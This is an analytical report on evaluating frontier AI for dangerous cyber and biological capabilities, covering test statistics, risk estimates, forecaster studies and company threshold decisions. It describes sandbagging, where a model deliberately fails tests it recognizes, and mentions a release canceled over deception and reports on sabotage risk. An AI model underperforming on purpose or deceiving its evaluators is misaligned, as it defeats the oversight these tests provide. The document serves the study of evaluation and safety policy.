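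This plan is already out of date for the most capable models. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 13 of the 14 HonestCyberEval tasks. Any current frontier model would presumably score high enough on the screen to need the harder tests, so running the screen first would reveal nothing. The screen could still show that small, specialized models don't need the harder tests.

Mougan and colleagues say that weighing an evaluation's information against its burden needs more research and, in the end, a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Their balancing step is also somewhat circular, because it relies on the risk estimate that the tests are supposed to provide. They suggest starting from early indicators, such as the training data and the number of likely users.

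### What information is worth

Decision theory can put information and the burden of testing on the same scale. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information in the usual way, as how much a signal would reduce a person's expected loss if they made the best use of it.

In the example, the best choice without further information is to release the model with strong safeguards, at an average cost of $387 million. A developer who knew which group was right would choose standard release for $1 million, safeguards for $60 million or withholding for $800 million. With equal weights, these average $287 million:

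value of perfect information = 387 − 287 = $100 million

No test of the risk can be worth more than that to this developer. The figure is also the average regret from choosing safeguards. Since that regret never exceeds $250 million, even people who reject the equal weights can agree that information is worth at most $250 million.

Most of the value of testing comes from learning whether the pessimists are right. A test that showed only this would be worth about $86 million, while one that showed only whether the optimists are right would be worth about $16 million. The developer should therefore look for evidence that the risk is very high, and shouldn't pay much to learn whether it is low or very low.

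Real tests are worth less than perfect ones. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a paper on companies' trial projects, treats the value of perfect information only as an upper bound. It values each experiment by the information it can provide, and recommends against running one that costs more than that value unless there is another reason to run it. The $5 million test from the discussion of triggers misses a fifth of real dangers and raises false alarms a tenth of the time. It is worth about $17 million, which is a sixth of the value of perfect information but still more than the test costs.

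The cyber evaluations are very cheap by this standard. Model usage for the entire CyberGym study of eleven models cost less than a thousandth of what perfect information is worth in the example. Even with staff time included, the evaluations are cheap enough that a developer should run all the useful ones rather than try to pick the least burdensome.

A useful test must be able to change what someone does. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation is valuable only when a repair depends on it. In the deployment it examines, findings arrived every two weeks but the system in use changed only three times, which suggests that repairs were the bottleneck. More frequent testing would probably have achieved little. Similarly, a company that has already decided to release a model gains nothing from testing it except perhaps results to publish.

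Calculating the value of information sets an upper limit on how much effort is justified to learn the risk, but it doesn't remove deep uncertainty. Testing a model reveals only part of the risk. Even a perfect measurement of its hacking ability would not settle a disagreement about how many people would use that ability for an attack.

### What a clean result proves

A model that fails at a dangerous task in all ten test attempts may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds in a quarter of attempts, for example, has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

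If every one of *n* independent trials fails, the highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large. For ten trials it is about 26%. The last column of the table shows how often someone who could try 100 times would succeed at least once if the true rate were at that limit.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still possible | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
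|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 13% |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Software attackers can often retry easily, so even 299 failed attempts in a row are not very reassuring. The bottom row matches the acceptable uplift of 1 in 100,000 per person derived earlier from a regulator's risk limit. Nobody could run the number of trials in that row if each one took a person several weeks in a laboratory.

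The number of trials needed also affects which test is necessary in the legal sense. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) selects 200 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks and finds that four models' scores on the subset are within one percentage point of their scores on the full set. The full set therefore looks excessive for measuring average ability, but not for showing that a model almost never succeeds. If we treat the tasks as repeated trials of one ability, which is a rough assumption, a model that fails every task in the subset could still have a success rate as high as 1.5%, compared with 0.2% if it fails every task in the full set.

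These figures assume the trials are independent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that testers often write many prompts from the same template, so a model that refuses one tends to refuse the rest. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 299 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to more than 3%.

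Kaur nonetheless defends clean results against critics who consider them close to worthless. Suppose a dangerous model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the odds that it is dangerous fall almost fourteenfold. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the same result would reduce the odds by less than 3%. A clean result is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

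How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Kaur derives a rule from the costs of the two errors:

required reduction in the odds = (cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a false alarm) × prior odds of danger

For the developer in the example, a missed danger is about 180 times as bad as needless safeguards, and with equal weights the odds that the pessimists are right are 1 to 2. To justify leaving out the safeguards, clean test results would have to reduce those odds about 90-fold, even if both of the other groups were as optimistic as the most optimistic one. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, that takes about 900 independent trials.

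Better tests need far fewer trials. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. Each failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold, so three are more than enough. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it includes, because the attackers adapt each attempt to the last. A second trial means starting again with different people or without sharing information from the first.

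The 90% figure needs evidence, however. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the testers try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If they fail to bring out the ability there, failing to find it in the new model is little evidence that it's absent. Kaur says AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

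Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety in studies that compare how well people do a task with and without a model, because a small study will often find no significant difference even when the model helps a great deal. They recommend making the study large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and then checking whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, likewise ask companies to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, without which a company can explain away almost any score.

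### Why a low score may not mean low ability

The statistics account only for chance. A model can also fail hundreds of times because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, which evaluators call poor elicitation.

Small choices in how a model is tested can change the results a lot. In CyberGym, OpenAI's GPT-5 triggered 7.7% of the flaws at first and 22.0% when Wang and colleagues switched on its "thinking" mode. In BountyBench, one OpenAI agent refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, which lowers its score but doesn't show that it lacks the skill. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that the format of a test can change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The number of attempts also matters, because a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

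The Code of Practice therefore requires companies to test a model with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. Companies must also give their evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the duty to test skillfully with what eight companies had disclosed about their methods. Disclosure helps, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company stopped testing too soon.

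A test can also be too hard to give any warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated computer network called Zero Energy, with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12.

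Twelve successes in a row imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. The earlier failures accurately reflected what those models could do, but they gave no sign of how close the next models would be to succeeding. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". This is a good reason to include tasks of intermediate difficulty, on which scores rise before a model can complete the whole attack.

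The most troubling explanation for a low score is that the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More trials don't help, because a model that recognizes the test can deliberately fail all of them. A positive control may not help either if the reference model tries its best and the new one doesn't. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses game theory to analyze the problem and describes a well-designed evaluation as one that the AI cannot distinguish from real use. This standard is hard to meet because real use includes things no tester would allow, such as attacks on actual hospitals.

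Low scores therefore deserve less trust than high ones. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown it can do so under the test conditions, but a failure may be due to the model, the testers or the task.

### When waiting costs more than it teaches

Testing should stop when the next test would cost more than it is expected to save. The developer in the example should choose safeguards at any risk between 1 in 1,800 and 7.5%. If the evidence places the risk firmly in that range, more testing wastes money, even though the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Continuing until the testers are confident, as Mougan and colleagues suggest, therefore isn't always the right rule.

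Delay is often the largest cost of testing. In the example, a year's release is worth $800 million, so each week of waiting loses about $15 million, unless the pessimists are right and the developer should withhold the model anyway. Allowing for that possibility, the expected cost of a week's delay is about $10 million. Perfect information would justify waiting almost ten weeks, and the $5 million test would justify waiting little more than one.

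The Code of Practice suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Holding back the model that long for this test alone would cost about $41 million on average, more than three times the test's value net of its price. Large human trials are even harder to justify on these numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues say such trials can take months while models improve from week to week, so the results may describe a model the company has already replaced. They propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a limit. This would save time, but the prediction could fail for a model that differs from the earlier ones, which is when a trial would be most useful.

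If the possible loss is much larger, say $10 trillion, and the weights are equal, the developer should withhold the model unless it learns something reassuring. Testing then causes no delay, because the model would not be on sale anyway. The developer can always avoid the catastrophe by withholding the model, so information can save at most the cost of withholding it needlessly, and perfect information is therefore worth only about $250 million.

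A developer can also test without waiting, either by running evaluations during training, as the Code's trigger points encourage, or by releasing the model with safeguards to a limited group and continuing to test. A developer that lets people download the model can't use the second option and has to finish testing before release.

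## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough to act on

Estimating risk from a test result requires estimating how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed outside the test, and how much damage each success would do. People who weigh expected harm think such estimates can be good enough to guide a decision, but many who prefer thresholds or robust measures doubt it. Several groups have now tried to make these estimates, so there is some evidence on the question.

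### Putting a price on AI hacking

Cybercrime is the most promising place to start because it happens all the time and victims report some of it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to use that record to derive a minimum threshold that all AI companies could share. They consider ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the sabotage of critical infrastructure, and estimate for each

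expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They start from a world without AI, in which they assume cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. That figure comes from another team's review of 27 earlier estimates, which drew on surveys of British businesses and American individuals and on global spending on security. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, so the total depends heavily on which losses are counted.

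Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack and then estimate what a model would add. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million in harm per success. They suppose that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

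Across all ten kinds, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model.

The 60% is a test result. Testers put models into a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
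| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o was allowed to read and write only a tenth as much text as the other models, and models get further on this network when that limit is higher. In an earlier round, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the same probability by multiplying estimates for each phase of an attack, and got 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold difference between the two results as an open question.

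Most of the other inputs are their own guesses, and they say so. They guessed how the $500 billion divides among the kinds of attack, how many attempts a model would add, and how successful the extra attempts would be where no test exists. They also chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion.

The estimate depends more on the guesses than on the test. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud, common malware and ransomware against small businesses, and performance on the 32-step network is little guide to any of these. With the same guesses, a model that never completed the network would still add $49.9 billion. That is about 50 times the $1 billion benchmark that Anterola and colleagues use for acceptable harm, compared with about 68 times for one of the best models, so the calculation does little to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

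The total could also be far too low or too high. Anterola and colleagues apply the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals in the six less sophisticated categories also used the model and did equally well, the total would be about $164 billion. But the calculation also leaves out how the model helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues point out that $18 billion would remain even if defenders canceled out all the extra low-skill crime, but defenders could also use the model against crime that would have happened anyway. Reducing the $500 billion by 14% would offset the entire increase.

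### How much access is too much

Dividing the benchmark by the total gives the share of the harm that safeguards could let through:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

To stay under $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure, meaning the harm that a form of release allows, to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That limit rises to 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion and falls to 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

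Anterola and colleagues guess that ordinary safety filters leave 58% of the harm and that restricting access to vetted customers leaves about half a percent. By those estimates only vetting meets their 1.5% target, but nobody has measured either figure. Anterola and colleagues intend the target for auditors, who would need to find out how often criminals pass identity checks, break into customers' accounts or get around the monitoring.

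The $1 billion benchmark fits poorly. It comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to the damage from a single incident, but most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each. If it were a limit on the yearly total, it would allow cybercrime to rise by 0.2%. No survey could detect such a small change in a quantity known only to within a factor of ten.

Anterola and colleagues draw a firm conclusion only about public access, which exceeds the benchmark at both ends of the interval. That conclusion is fairly robust. To reject it, one would have to believe either that their guesses about extra attempts are at least 14 times too high, even on the lowest baseline, or that the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm. The second belief is not unreasonable, and the calculation can't test it.

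### A trigger without the dollars

They propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks on the 32-step network is distinguishable from zero, using a fixed text budget and a number of trials chosen in advance. No model had completed the network before 2026, so they treat the first completions as a real change in what models can do. The threshold does not use the $67.9 billion figure, and they say it would stand even if someone revised the dollar figures.

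To keep the trigger from depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But any success at all meets that condition. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.25% after one success in ten trials and 0.0025% after one in a thousand. The result therefore depends heavily on how many times the testers try. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would meet the condition in about 10% of ten-trial tests and 63% of hundred-trial tests.

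If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes in ten, which Mythos Preview achieved and GPT-5.5 did not. Anterola and colleagues avoid figures like 5% because somebody would have to defend them. The flaw does little damage if the trigger only adds safeguards that take little effort, but it would matter much more if the trigger led to withholding the model.

The proposal also has higher levels for models that, without help, can find new flaws or break into well-defended targets. These levels matter more now that the strongest models are well past the lowest one.

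For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues don't estimate harm, because nothing comparable has happened before. Their threshold is progress at five times the earlier pace for at least three months. Three months at that pace gives 12 extra months of progress (4 × 3), the same as Anthropic's threshold of double the pace for a year (1 × 12). On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, about 2.7 times the earlier pace, so that model did not cross the fivefold threshold.

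### Replacing the guesses

Better inputs might make the dollar estimate usable. Anterola and colleagues build on a method by Murray and colleagues (2025), which has six steps: define scenarios, model each one, estimate the risk without AI, choose test scores that indicate the risk, estimate how much AI adds, and combine the results. Where data are missing, Murray and colleagues use Delphi studies, in which experts give estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. They also use language models to simulate experts. A computer then repeatedly draws each input at random from its plausible range, which produces a range for the risk instead of one number.

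Anterola and colleagues skipped that last step, which would have been informative because errors partly cancel when the inputs are independent. If three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three either way, their product could be wrong by a factor of about seven either way, rather than 27. The resulting range is still roughly 45-fold, but it can fall entirely on one side of a break-even probability.

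Expert estimates of this kind are scarce, though. Barrett and colleagues (2025) prepared the cyber scenarios that Anterola and colleagues draw on, but human experts assessed how much AI adds in only one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. In that scenario, AI helped most with breaking in and running malicious code. On the 32-step network, models struggle later, when they have to move between machines and take data out. Part of the gap between 8.4% and 60% may come from applying estimates for one kind of attack to another.

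In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain quantities whose probabilities depend on one another, so that someone who learns one can update the rest. They criticize many existing thresholds for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, and use phishing to show how to break a broad worry into measurable variables. They don't propose a threshold themselves.

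A network can represent causes that several steps share. Suppose an attack has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 25% of the time. But if half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, the attack succeeds 41% of the time. The cyber model of Anterola and colleagues leaves out links like this. When two people disagree about the total, they can also use a network to find which link they disagree about. But a network still needs a number for every link, and some of those numbers would come from the same experts.

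### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. They wrote that "none of the three is observable": sophisticated attacks have been so rare that their number is effectively zero, nobody has observed the probability of completing every stage, and the casualties are hypothetical. A bad estimate for biology may never conflict with the data, whereas one for cybercrime eventually will.

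Analysts can at least describe the structure of an attack. An attacker must complete a series of stages, some requiring mostly information and others physical skill or materials. Suppose that planning succeeds half the time and everything after it succeeds 1% of the time. The attack then succeeds 0.5% of the time, and even perfect planning advice would only raise that to 1%. Help with the hands-on stages could raise it much further. Anterola and colleagues warn that these barriers are weakening as laboratories automate, and that an attacker with several routes through a stage needs only one to work.

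Existing tests mostly cover the information stages. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative about new models, although some hard tasks, which may be relevant to real risks, still are. Trials with people address the question more directly but have been small. Anthropic found that experts' plans scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5. The limit set in advance was 2. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and Anterola and colleagues note that the difference between the two ratios may be noise.

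### What novices managed in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work, according to a piece written for METR (2026) by one of the researchers behind a large trial. That trial is the best evidence so far on any factor in the biological estimate.

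In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without guidance, on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI.

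Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

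However, so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval is more useful than the headline result. It spans a factor of about 3.5, so people whose estimates of the risk from these models differ by a factor of 10,000 must disagree mainly about something else, such as how many people would attempt an attack or how bad an attack would be. Trials can't settle those questions, but they can keep people from arguing about a factor that explains little of their disagreement.

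The models are old, however. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and were given GPT-5 only near the end. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

A reanalysis suggests that newer models would help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) draws on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model.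 Only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those may have managed the hands-on part.

If all 60 people who requested materials had succeeded at the same rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the original result is probably less reassuring now.

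In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on computers rather than in a laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). This effect is far larger than the one Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's new model or a competitor's to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and found nothing statistically significant.

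*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained people, but most results were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. The models refused requests from half of the people who had access to them, so the trial measured safeguards as well as ability. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are both far behind the current frontier.

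### What forecasters made of the evidence

A trial measures one factor, and somebody has to judge what the result implies for the risk of a disaster. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to do this before and after they saw the laboratory results. The group was made up of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

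| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups' median forecasts were too high, and the people who knew most about laboratory work were the least accurate, though the groups were too small for the ranking to mean much.

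Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed substantially. They saw the results and the forecasts together, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the evidence and how much from people moving toward the group, which makes a decision easier but does not improve the estimate.

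The forecasters did think such trials were relevant. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of the outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They didn't expect that result soon, predicting 7% success with AI in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about 2026 models.

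### Whether a poor estimate is better than none

Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates have neither a record nor a precise model behind them. This objection is fair for biology, where Anterola and colleagues tried to make such estimates and reached much the same conclusion. It is less fair for ordinary cybercrime, which does have a record, although a poor one.

The forecasting results also support them. Selecting the forecasters who did best on a smaller question does not resolve the disagreement. The 15 people who predicted the trial best had a median of 0.18% for the outbreak, close to everyone else's, and the middle half of their estimates still spanned a factor of more than 70. Waiting would hardly help either. If one forecaster gives a yearly probability of 0.3% and another 0.005%, it would take about a thousand years without an outbreak to favor the lower number by 20 to 1.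 Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to check, because no one would be left to find that a forecast had been too low.

Refusing to give a number still implies one, but recognizing this doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. Disagreement about the risk therefore matters if it would change the decision. If the trial found the fivefold uplift that Parry and colleagues described, the median forecaster would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of an outbreak causing $1 trillion in harm, or $4 billion in expected harm. Assuming the same proportional increase, a forecaster who started at 0.005% would add about $67 million, and one who started at 1% would add about $13 billion. Safeguards that cost $50 million and removed 90% of the increase would be worth buying on all three estimates. Withholding the model, which would cost another $750 million, would be worthwhile only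 on the highest estimate.

So forecasters whose estimates differ 200-fold can agree that safeguards are justified without settling whether to withhold the model. That agreement assumes that a single model causes the whole increase, though. If the model caused less than about five-sixths of it, the forecaster who started at 0.005% would reject the safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people should be restricted on the basis of a number that many reasonable people reject, and calculating the number better would not resolve that doubt. It applies much more strongly to a ban on releasing models than to a company's decision to spend its own money on filters. But a government that permits a release also relies on an estimate, which the people who would suffer in an outbreak could reasonably reject.

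## What companies did when they could not rule a threshold out

AI companies have had to act while forecasters still disagree. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly had to decide what to do about a model near one of their capability thresholds, sometimes when they could not show that the model was below it. Their decisions are the best evidence so far on whether thresholds lead companies to act when acting is expensive.

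| Date | Model and danger | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, biology | Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the risk was low | Added filters, access controls and tighter security |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's coming models, biology | They were approaching the High threshold | Strengthened safeguards and testing in advance |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's coming models, hacking | Any of them might reach High | Planned as though each one would |
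| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Below the threshold, but hard to rule out | Published a report on sabotage risk |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, hacking | Critical level not ruled out, later confirmed | Paused some work, added monitoring, delayed release by weeks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, deception | Below the company's safety standard | Canceled the release |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2, biology | Below the higher threshold | Did not trigger the stronger response |

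### Acting on suspicion in biology

Anthropic planned its response well before it needed one. In October 2024, seven months before releasing Opus 4, it published plans for four layers of protection against people seeking help with weapons. It would vet users who needed looser restrictions, filter requests and answers in real time, search past conversations for suspicious patterns, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

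Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says the company activated these protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was also inconclusive.

A company that waited for proof of danger would have gone at least nine months without the filters. One that had promised to stop until it could prove safety would have stopped for at least as long, over a danger nobody had demonstrated. The "cannot rule out" standard worked here because the response was worth making on suspicion alone.

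It still took a lot of work, because the filters had to run inside every product, including those that other companies host, and staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting busy departments to cooperate and doubts they would have otherwise, but he is unsure whether the result deserved so much of the company's attention. He has similar doubts about security. Anthropic concentrated on protecting its model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and may have neglected duller measures that protect against more kinds of attack, a loss that wouldn't appear in a budget for safeguards.

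In June 2025, OpenAI said its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts. It took the same approach to cybersecurity in December. The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity came out two months later, so the early start was useful, though it gave OpenAI little time.

### A threshold that became hard to rule out

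In February 2026, Anthropic reached a different conclusion on evidence that sounds rather similar. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it also said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Under a strict "cannot rule out" standard, that admission would probably have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic didn't do so, but it did part of what crossing the threshold would have required. Its policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable,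 and it published the Opus 4.6 report on the day it announced the verdict.

That is a reasonable way to handle a doubtful case, since a report takes little work and the company would soon have had to write a similar one anyway. But outsiders can't tell how close the call was. The company also owed the report under a separate promise, so the threshold itself did not trigger any action.

### What Anthropic's rewrite dropped and added

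Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and GovAI's comparison with the previous version identifies several things that Anthropic removed:

- The implied promise to pause. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.
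- The ladder of safety levels, which had specified safeguards for two levels beyond current models. Version 3.0 covers only the next one.
- The company's own commitment to security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state. This is now a recommendation to the whole industry.
- The entry-level researcher threshold, along with the duty to write an affirmative case.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons, which no longer appear among the risks.

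Anthropic's main reason was that one company pausing alone might not make the world safer. It kept its existing safeguards and in April added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause if it chose to.

Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document in place of the promises. One, the Risk Report, covers every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, including at least those that do large-scale research with no human involved. Anthropic says it will explain in these reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is the balancing step of the proportionality test, carried out in public by a company with a financial interest in the answer. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly on the grounds that the risk is small compared with what competitors already create, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit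 Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. One goal is to keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development to spot suspicious behavior by staff or models. Another is for its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined.

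Some of the first goals were easier, and a company that sets its own goals can always include a few it is sure to meet. By April 2, about five weeks after the Roadmap began, Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is a poor measure of safety, and the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

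Williams and Freund of GovAI first reacted to the rewrite "rather negative[ly]" but viewed it more favorably after a closer reading. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. They worry less about this than other critics do, because they had never much expected Anthropic to pause and the old policy already contained an escape clause. They like the Risk Reports, particularly the coverage of internal models, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break. They also list promises that Anthropic could easily have made but didn't, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above some level of capability.

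### Pressure on the people who judge

Karnofsky defends the rewrite largely by describing how the old policy affected the people assessing the models. If they found that a model had crossed the next biology threshold, or the higher of the two AI research thresholds, Anthropic would have needed to protect the model's weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defenses in that time without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same.

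Declaring one of those thresholds crossed would therefore have meant declaring a pause. Karnofsky describes feeling enormous pressure every day to find that the models lacked the abilities and that the safeguards were on schedule. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable calls, but wanted it gone.

This account comes from someone who was arguing for the change, which is a reason to trust it somewhat less, although it is also an awkward admission for a company's adviser, which counts in its favor. Crossing the entry-level researcher threshold would not have forced a pause, so the account doesn't directly explain the verdict on Opus 4.6.

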